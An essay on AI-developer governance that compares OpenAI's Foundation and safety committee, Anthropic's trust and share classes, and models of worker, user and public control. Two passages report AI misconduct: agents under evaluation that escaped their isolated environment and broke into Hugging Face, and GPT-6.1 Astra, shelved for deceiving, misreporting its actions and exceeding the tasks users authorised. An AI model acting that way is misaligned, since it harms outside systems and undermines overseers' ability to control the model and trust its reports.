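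Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant adds to this temptation by rewarding rapid growth. That concern is somewhat weaker under the terms OpenAI describes, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and a few months' delay now would hardly affect the price in 2040.

### Who can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) named Altman, the chief executive, as one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to supervise himself. He had left the committee by September, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, and that month the board adopted the resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

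Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designated alternate ordinarily then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But the committee can demand further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model satisfies every threshold in the policy.

A power to halt a release is weaker than a power to approve it, because a committee that can only object has to notice the problem in time, whereas a model that needs approval stays unreleased until the committee has looked at it. California's agreement provides for "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but the details are in a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that neither has published. The September 2024 resolution is also secret. The Preparedness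 Framework can't settle which power the committee has, because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the recapitalisation.

The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had held a model back, and that nobody had resisted. This suggests that the committee does review models before release and that management listens to it. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could also mean that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

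A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The danger arose during testing, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. But the committee also has authority over safety practices during development, so it could perhaps have stopped the evaluation if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

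The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety. It also suggests that the Foundation isn't making full use of its position, since the agreement entitles it to staff from OpenAI Group at no charge and gives its board the final decision on how many it reasonably needs. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so a founder copying this structure should give the committee a budget to hire its own.

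### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

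The public record doesn't show who made the decision, which limits its value as evidence that the structure works, even though OpenAI gave up a new product the day before its annual developer conference. Rai attributes the decision to OpenAI, as does Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. Neither reports a decision by Altman, a vote by either board, or any action by the Safety and Security Committee.

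Jain, who works for the company, described the problem as a trade-off. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report, explains that developers have to keep a model within its limits without making it lazy about difficult tasks. This sounds like managers explaining their own decision, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI might have sent Jain to explain a halt that the committee had ordered. The committee could also have influenced the decision just by asking questions, as Kolter said it had done with other models.

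If Altman made the decision, it shows that OpenAI's management was willing to give up a launch for safety, which managers of an ordinary shareholder company may also do. If the committee overruled him, it would be the clearest known case of the charity stopping a product the company wanted to sell. The attorneys general could have required OpenAI to publish who decided and whether the committee voted whenever it cancels or delays a model on safety grounds. A founder can easily put the same requirement in the charter.

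### If OpenAI goes public

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It later postponed its plans, as Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports, citing Reuters. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would list when it felt the time was right.

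OpenAI also has a financial reason to go public. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the March funding round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. If the bankers or new investors want weaker Class N rights, OpenAI Group will need the Foundation's written approval. Nine of the 11 directors who would currently vote on that approval are also directors of OpenAI Group.

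## Putting a trust in charge of the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wanted a body outside the company to have a say over its board, but they used a trust instead of a charity. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's directors, including those the trust elects, have to consider investors' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors at that time had no duty to make money for investors.

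Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat. She seems right, since Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive as any other board can, though the trust affects who sits on it.

### The trust of 2023

Anthropic was already a PBC in 2023 when it finished a funding round and amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, presents this addition to the basic PBC form as Anthropic's main innovation.

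The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Most trusts hold property for named people, who can sue trustees for misusing it. A purpose trust has no such people, so someone else must be able to enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the same lawyers as saying that Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust. This power probably matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules. Even so, the company and its shareholders are the parties the trustees are supposed to keep in check, and neither represents the public.

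The trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the design keeps them from having a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders' influence over who serves should fade, although trustees may keep choosing people similar to themselves.

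The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages, as Anthropic reached milestones based on time and money raised. At the end of 2023 it could elect one of five directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would gain the right to elect a second that July and a third that November, though finding suitable people could take longer.

Even at full strength, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the company's 2026 prospectus the same way. The trustees also have no general power to halt a release, though a committee of OpenAI's Foundation does. If they think a model is dangerous, they can advise the board and management. They can also replace the directors they elected if those directors won't listen, but that is slow when the problem is urgent.

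### Five classes of shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. It had already sent confidential drafts to the US securities regulator. A lawyer's comparison of seven drafts, in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), shows that the first draft had no special share for the founders and left control with the trust. A later draft added a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most questions, so their guaranteed majority arose from the listing and was not part of the 2023 design.

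| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | Most shareholder questions, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | A full share in profits and in any rise in value |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon; Anthropic's public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
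| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors | Nothing |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders formed (one share) | Most shareholder questions, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special questions | Nothing |

Class N stock means different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's lets the Foundation appoint the board, while Anthropic's has no vote and becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Google and Amazon therefore share in Anthropic's success but can't vote in its elections. The public benefit fund, to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, doesn't vote either.

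Class E is the most unusual of the five classes. According to a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. This gives employees who plan to donate their money more influence than other employees on the few questions where Class E votes count.

Anthropic went public in November, pricing 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had told investors to expect. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the shares opened on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at around $2 trillion. About 956 million of the shares were new, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, so nearly all of the money went to the company. The founders sold almost all the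 rest, about $280 million of stock each.

### Three seats, or four

News reports disagree about how much of the board the trust controls. NPR gives it the power to appoint four of the seven directors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report that quotes the filing, explains why that is only partly true:

- The trust elects three directors on its own.
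- The other shareholders elect three. The founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide these elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

So the trust chooses candidates for four seats but has full discretion over only three of them. Class T directors make up a majority of the board, as promised in the prospectus, but that majority includes one director whom the founders' committee had to find acceptable.

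Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has the votes to elect most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on the nominating committee. The trust's majority has thus helped a founder onto the committee that limits that majority. (The founders' own voting share might have earned Anthropic the exemption anyway.)

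Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop the risky release in the earlier example and the founders' three directors want to go ahead. The seventh director casts the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees can't bring in a replacement unless the committee agrees. If the seat is empty, the board splits three to three and the motion to stop the release fails, so management can proceed. A vacancy therefore helps management whenever management wants to act.

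One advantage of the rule is that the founders' committee can't remove a seventh director it finds too cautious unless the trust agrees. Because neither side can dismiss that director alone, he or she may be the most independent member of the board, at least until the term ends. But the committee can refuse consent to any candidate likely to use that independence, so the first appointment matters a lot. A designer who wants the trust to have a real majority should let it fill all four seats and give the committee, at most, a right to be consulted.

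### How four founders direct the vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the founders Daniela and Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each member has one vote, and the majority decides how to cast the whole 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members are therefore enough. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

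The founders also have ordinary Class A shares, which gave each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven therefore cast about 61% of the votes. If they split four to three and the three voted their Class A shares against the majority, the four would still have about 56%.

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, so they could sell most of their stock and still decide shareholder elections.

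If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as all the other votes. The seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could if one left. If 55% of the other votes then favoured a proposal, 55% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, and the proposal would pass. In a deadlock, the public shareholders therefore decide questions over which they otherwise have no power.

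### Who has to agree

The founders, the trust and the board can each veto some decisions but have no say in others. The table is based on the assumptions that all seven directors vote and that changes to the mission follow Delaware's ordinary rule for amending a charter, under which the board proposes a change and a majority of the voting stock approves it. Anthropic's charter may set stricter requirements.

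| Decision | Who must agree now | After the founders' share lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove three of the Class T directors | The trust | The trust |
| Appoint or remove the seventh director | The trust and the nominating committee | Probably the same, but the founders may no longer control the committee |
| Elect the other three directors | Any four founders | Holders of a majority of Class A votes, with only some seats up each year |
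| Dismiss the chief executive | Any four directors | Any four directors |
| Change the mission | Any four directors and any four founders | Any four directors and a majority of shareholders |
| Override the trust by dissolving it | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Unclear |

Changing the mission could be easier than dissolving the trust. The founders' three directors and the seventh could propose new wording over the objections of the trust's other three, and four founders could then approve it. Class T stock generally has no vote on such changes. The trust would survive, but its directors would be protecting a different mission. OpenAI's rule is better because the company can't change its mission without the Foundation's written approval. Anyone copying Anthropic's structure should give the trust the same veto and check whether the charter already contains one.

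The last row of the table only partly answers an old question about shareholders' power over the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and its lawyers called this a "failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajorities had to be. If Google and Amazon could have supplied most of the votes, the trust would have depended on their willingness to leave it alone.

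NPR says the 2026 rule requires all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders to agree before the trust can be removed. If so, investors can no longer remove the trust against the founders' wishes, and any one founder can block its removal. It is unclear whether the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority. If it does, the seven founders can remove the trust without anyone else's votes, provided they all agree. The critics who have studied the prospectus say the founders would need their employees' help, which suggests either that the Class F share doesn't count or that the employees' Class E votes reduce its weight.

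### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date, but according to KSL it lapses once most of the founders are gone, and the Class E shares expire with it. Public shareholders will then decide the elections that the founders decide now, and the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms.

Such a "staggered" board slows down a hostile buyer. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, someone who bought most of the Class A stock could replace at most three in the first year. While the trust had its Class T share, the buyer could never win more than three seats. Without that share in place, the buyer would need two annual elections to win four. Investors have mostly turned against staggered boards because directors who seldom face election can ignore shareholders, but for Anthropic's founders that independence is part of the appeal.

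The prospectus also considers what would happen if the Class T share ended up with someone who doesn't support the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. This offers some protection, but those provisions mostly require directors to balance interests, and a hostile holder would choose directors who balanced them differently.

The trust should become stronger when the founders leave, because no other shareholder will automatically hold a majority and one group is less likely to control the nominating committee. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he expects the founders to leave well after the period in which Anthropic believes AI will change the world most. If he is right, the founders will still be in charge when the most important safety decisions come up, before the trust is at its strongest.

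### Stability and protection from takeover

The founders' first argument for the structure is that it protects the company from outside pressure. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote and elect none of the trust's directors. A bidder would have to persuade the founders and the board. Investors who dislike an expensive delay can sell their shares, but they can't vote the directors out. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus warns investors of this, and of decisions that may hurt the business in the short, medium or long term.

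Stability was also an aim in 2023. Hadfield told TheWrap that the founders didn't want the company "to fall apart". The phased start gave investors and trustees time to get used to each other. A trust that can only change directors is also less likely to cause a sudden crisis than a charity whose board runs the business. Most members of OpenAI's old board, which had more power, lost their seats within days of using it.

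Founder control is also less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX, where one person holds most of the votes. Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote. The founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may seldom disagree, but no founder can change the company's direction alone.

The trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation but less powerful. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation owns a large part of the business. Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, and none of those announced since the first group sits on its board. However, the Foundation can replace its company's whole board and stop a release, while the trust can do neither. Two attorneys general also had leverage over OpenAI that none had over Anthropic.

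### Whether the founders could overrule the trust

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally in a dispute over safety and neutralise the trustees' power. His example was a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests.

The alliance seems unlikely over a delay of that size. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, a little under 12% of a $2 trillion company. If the release in the example added $1.5 billion to Anthropic's value, their share would be about $174 million, an average of $33,000 each. Most of them are already millionaires on paper. For that amount, few would dissolve the trust that Anthropic advertises as its safeguard. A shareholder vote might also take nearly as long as the tests.

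By contrast, if a decision to stop building frontier models halved the share price, employees would lose about $116 billion, or $22 million each on average, and each founder would lose more than $10 billion. A trust would also be most useful when such a decision had to be made. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the employees with the most Class E votes have pledged shares too, so much of the loss would fall on the causes they support. This weakens the selfish motive to keep building, but people can persuade themselves that the good a risky model's profits will do justifies building it, as could happen at the OpenAI Foundation.

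The requirement that all seven founders agree is the best protection against this. It gives the most cautious founder a veto, and some of the seven have spent much of their careers on safety research. But the founders can often get their way without dissolving anything. Four founders choose three directors, their committee has to accept the seventh, and these four directors can outvote the trust's other three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

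The trust can't reliably make united founders do something they oppose. It is more useful when they are divided, or when a director needs support in asking awkward questions. It would also be more useful if dissolving it took longer. A charter could require the founders to publish their reasons and wait six months before a dissolution took effect, during which the trust would keep all its powers. The founders could then still dissolve a trust that had gone badly wrong, but not quickly enough to win an argument about a release.

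### Who the trustees are

Critics of the trust have complained that Anthropic's own executives chose its first members. Someone has to appoint the first members of any new body, so it is more useful to look at whom the trustees have chosen since.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health and now chairs the trust. The members Anthropic has named more recently come from government, law and economics. Richard Fontaine worked on national security in the White House and the State Department, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has a background in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke ran the US central bank. Shah and these three all made their names outside technical AI safety work. Thezvi concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI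 safety body".

This would matter less if the trustees appointed directors with the missing expertise. They chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as one of the directors. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. OpenAI's equivalent committee has two AI researchers, Christiano and Zico Kolter. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies also have to decide whether a profitable product is safe enough to sell. But drug regulators tell companies which trials to run and can refuse approval. Nobody does this for frontier AI models, so Anthropic's directors have to judge for themselves whether the tests were good enough, mostly by relying on the staff who ran them.

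Trustees can choose good directors without knowing how to train a model, and experience of government or large institutions may help them resist a persuasive chief executive. But they need someone who can tell a rigorous safety report from one that is merely reassuring. A trust deed could reserve one of the five places for a person who has tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and give the trustees a budget that the company can't cut to hire outside advisers.

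## Giving workers, users and the public a vote

A PBC's directors must consider the people the company affects, but those people have no vote on the board, even where a trust or a charity appoints it. Some companies do give outsiders a vote, mostly in Europe and outside the technology industry. A group's influence in such a company depends on its voting power as well as its seats, because a group can hold many seats and decide very little.

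### Seats and power

Suppose an AI developer has nine directors. Investors choose three, and workers, users and the general public choose two each. A motion needs five votes, and each group's directors vote together. Investors hold a third of the seats, but they can pass a motion with any one other group. The other groups can pass one without the investors only if all three agree.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures this advantage. If the groups come out in favour of a motion one at a time, a group's power is the share of all possible orders in which it supplies the deciding vote. Four groups have 24 possible orders. Investors are decisive when they come second (2 + 3 = 5) or third (4 + 3 = 7), which happens in 12 of the 24. They therefore hold half the power, and the other groups hold a sixth each.

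| Votes needed to pass | Investors' power | Power of each other group | Who can pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Investors and any one group, or the other three together |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Any three groups |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Investors and any two groups |
| 8 or 9 | 1/4 | 1/4 | All four groups |

The investors' extra seat gives them no advantage if six votes are required, but requiring seven restores their advantage because nothing can pass without them. Before raising the threshold to protect outsiders, a founder should therefore work out which combinations of votes would meet it.

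The effect also depends on what happens when a motion fails. If a new model needs the board's approval, any two groups can block it under the six-vote rule. If management may release the model unless the board objects, three of the four groups must agree to stop the release under the same rule.

The index treats every order as equally likely, but some alliances are much more likely than others. Workers at AI developers often own shares. If they always sided with the investors, the two groups would have five votes together and could run the company under the five-vote rule. If six votes were required, they would still hold two-thirds of the power but would need either users or the public to agree.

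### Codetermination in Germany

German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. The *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2004) lets employees elect a third of the supervisory board at many companies with more than 500 employees. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) generally gives employees half the seats, which is called parity codetermination.

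A developer with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have 12 supervisory directors, six for the shareholders and six for the employees. Four of the employees' directors must work at the company, including one from its executive staff, and the other two must represent trade unions. Employees vote directly unless they decide to elect delegates to vote for them. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, delegates normally do the voting.

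This equality disappears when the two sides disagree. Electing a chair takes two-thirds of the board, and if no candidate gets that, the shareholders' directors choose the chair alone. If a vote on the same subject ties twice, the chair gets a casting vote. United shareholders therefore win every 6–6 split, which gives them all the voting power and the workers none under the Shapley-Shubik index.

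Workers can still delay the appointment or dismissal of a manager, which requires a two-thirds majority of the board. If the vote falls short, a committee with members from both sides has a month to suggest a solution. The next vote needs only a simple majority, and the chair can use a casting vote only after that. Workers can also win outright if one shareholder director joins them.

For an AI developer, the more useful effect of having employee directors may be that the board gets better information. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw could tell a colleague on the board instead of relying on a manager to pass it on. German law forbids penalising employee directors for doing their job. Economists have mostly found codetermination's wider effects to be small.

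Workers might not always vote for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff supported him, and directors elected by the staff would probably have done the same.

Codetermination also gives a vote to only a small part of the people an AI developer affects. In Germany, a company's employees abroad don't vote, and the European Union's top court accepted this in a 2017 case about the travel company TUI. A developer that copied the rule could give a vote to its engineers at headquarters but not to the people abroad who label its training data. A Delaware company could include workers everywhere by creating a class of shares that elects directors, as Anthropic did for its trust, and giving its workforce control of those shares.

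### Cooperatives with several kinds of member

A cooperative can admit groups with different interests as members. Italy gave social cooperatives their own law in 1991. Some provide care or education, and others employ people who struggle to find work. Workers, users and volunteers can all join, normally with one vote each, and members who only supply capital may hold no more than a third of the votes.

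France followed in 2001 with the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif* (SCIC), or collective-interest cooperative. It must have at least three categories of member, including its employees and the people who use its services, according to an amendment published by the National Assembly. Volunteers, local authorities and investors can also join. Each member has one vote, but the cooperative can sort members into voting colleges and give each college a fixed share of the total vote, between 10% and 50%. A college's share of the vote may not depend on how much capital it supplied.

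An AI developer would need these colleges. If 10 million users and 5,000 workers had one vote each, the users would cast 99.95% of the votes. If users' votes instead counted for 40% of the total, workers' for 30% and investors' for 30%, no group could win alone, even if all its members voted the same way. But each worker's vote would count 1,500 times as much as each user's.

Colleges can also hold vetoes. Commown, a French cooperative that leases out electronic devices, can give up its cooperative status only with a two-thirds majority in every college, according to its *Statuts certifiés conformes* (2025). Just over a third of the voters in one college can therefore block the change.

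SCICs are growing in number, but they are small on average. Le Labo de l'ESS's *Les modèles socio-économiques des Scic* (2025) counts 1,417 SCICs in 2024, up from 1,060 in 2020, with a combined turnover of €1.6 billion, or about €1.1 million each. SCICs must keep 57.5% of their surplus in reserves that members can't divide among themselves, and they cap the return on members' shares. Even social impact funds have been reluctant to buy shares in them.

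A developer could avoid the capital problem by letting investors own most of a PBC while the cooperative holds only the shares that appoint the company's directors, much as Anthropic's trust does. The cooperative's members could live anywhere, but it would need a reliable way to stop one person from registering thousands of fake accounts.

This arrangement would still leave out people who don't use the product. A farmer who has never opened a chatbot can lose electricity in an AI-assisted cyberattack, and a cooperative would probably struggle to find and enrol everyone in that position.

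### Directors named by a public authority

A government can represent non-users, at least within its own borders. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a public fund half the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party. One would represent labour, and others would have expertise in AI safety or represent privacy and public safety interests.

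The commission would then name directors at each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that these directors would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when this hurts shareholders, who couldn't hold them liable for it. This duty is much stronger than a PBC's balancing duty. Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each board. With half the seats and no tie-breaking vote against them, the government's directors could block any motion but couldn't pass one on their own.

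The bill appears to cover every class of share, so the government might receive as much Class N stock as the OpenAI Foundation holds, and a second Class T share at Anthropic. The Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might then need the government's agreement to appoint directors they can now appoint alone.

American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, makes two main objections. The first is that politicians would use the seats for political ends, and companies would compete for their favour instead of for customers. The second is that the government's directors would bring the same goals to every rival company, which could weaken competition. The first objection seems right whichever party is in power. The second is less clear-cut for safety. A developer often hesitates to delay a model for fear that rivals won't do the same, and shared directors might make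 a joint delay easier. But the bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, which might rule out a joint delay.

Money could influence the public's directors as well. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Voters who came to rely on that payment might oppose a commissioner who slowed the industry down. People outside the United States, about 96% of the world's population, would get neither the payment nor a vote.

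The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, goes further on control. It would require frontier developers to become PBCs and put "50%+1" of the board under democratic control. On a nine-member board, that is five seats, enough to win any ordinary vote. The plan cites Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor as a precedent, but Norway has influence there because it owns about two-thirds of the shares.

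OpenAI has suggested something much weaker. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman's idea of public equity doesn't include the board seats Sanders wants. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz also favour partial public ownership, but mainly to raise money for the costs of mass layoffs and other harms, according to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*. Such plans could compensate people for some of the harm AI does to them, but they wouldn't let anyone stop a release.

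### A golden share

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, usually without a claim on profits. Governments have often kept one when privatising a strategic company. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The government can't sell the share, and it appoints one independent director. The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout* lists decisions that need the government's consent, including closing plants, moving the headquarters and cutting promised investment. President Trump was to hold the veto personally while in office, and government agencies will hold it under later presidents. In November 2025 he passed the veto to a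 Commerce Department official and named another to the board, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025).

*The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece hostile to the idea, says the government used the veto to keep an Illinois plant open. This helped the plant's workers, but they had no vote and couldn't have required the government to act.

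At an AI developer, a golden share might let the government veto selling control of the company, moving its most capable models abroad, or releasing a model that outside testers haven't examined. The government could block only the actions listed in the share's terms, so it couldn't use the share to order more safety research. One advantage over a board seat is that other directors couldn't outvote the government.

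Even so, a golden share might add little to the powers governments already have. The US government has limited access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without owning a share in either company. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a US order to keep them from foreign nationals, and OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*.

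The order also shows the difficulty of representing a worldwide public, because a government used its power over an AI developer to shut foreigners out. An analyst told Business Standard that if Washington took a stake, other countries would probably demand similar arrangements in return for access to their markets. If ten governments each held a worldwide veto, any one of them could stop a release everywhere. The charter could require several governments to object together, or limit each veto to the holder's own territory, though a territorial veto would work much like ordinary regulation.

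### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' panel represents the public without an election. Organisers invite people at random, then draw from those who accept a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts, debate among themselves and vote.

A panel of 99 citizens considered Ireland's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. The panel recommended a change, and voters approved one in a referendum in 2018. Like most such panels, it had influence but no power to change the law.

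This method suits a worldwide public better than any other in this section. A panel of 1,000 people drawn evenly from the world's population would include about 42 Americans. In 2021 organisers recruited 100 people by global lottery to discuss climate change, so the method is feasible, though expensive. One Project, a nonprofit, wants a permanent Global AI Assembly in which people drawn by lot would help set safety standards, according to the summary *Democratic AI to serve the public*.

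A panel would struggle to judge individual releases. Its members would need weeks to learn the subject, and a developer can't safely tell 1,000 people about a flaw that criminals could exploit. A better role for the panel would be to interview candidates and choose the public's two directors in the nine-seat example. Those directors could see confidential reports and vote on releases, and a new panel could replace them a few years later.

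Lobbyists would find it hard to capture a panel in advance, because nobody knows who will be on it. The people who choose the experts and the candidates have more influence over the result than any panel member, so the developer shouldn't employ them. Panel members answer to nobody afterwards, which makes it easier for them to be independent but means the rest of the public can't vote them out if they choose badly.

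### Consultation without a vote

AI developers have been more willing to ask the public for advice than to give it a vote. In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", or ways for the public to help decide how its models should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. After the projects finished, OpenAI set up a small team to build on them. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, and adopted some of their suggestions but rejected others.

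Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting "collective constitution". About half of the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests without performing worse. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for Claude. In January 2026 it replaced that document with a much longer one that its staff wrote.

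Both exercises led to some change, and both companies published what they did. But each company chose the question and decided which answers to use, and neither asked the public whether to release a model. A thousand Americans are also a poor sample of the people Claude affects.

Groves, Peppin and colleagues found this pattern in *Going public* (2023), before either project began. They interviewed 12 people, nine of them at commercial AI developers, between September 2022 and January 2023. Companies used public participation piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Staff who supported participation said it was expensive and that their company had little reason to be open about it. The sample was small, but the later projects fit the description.

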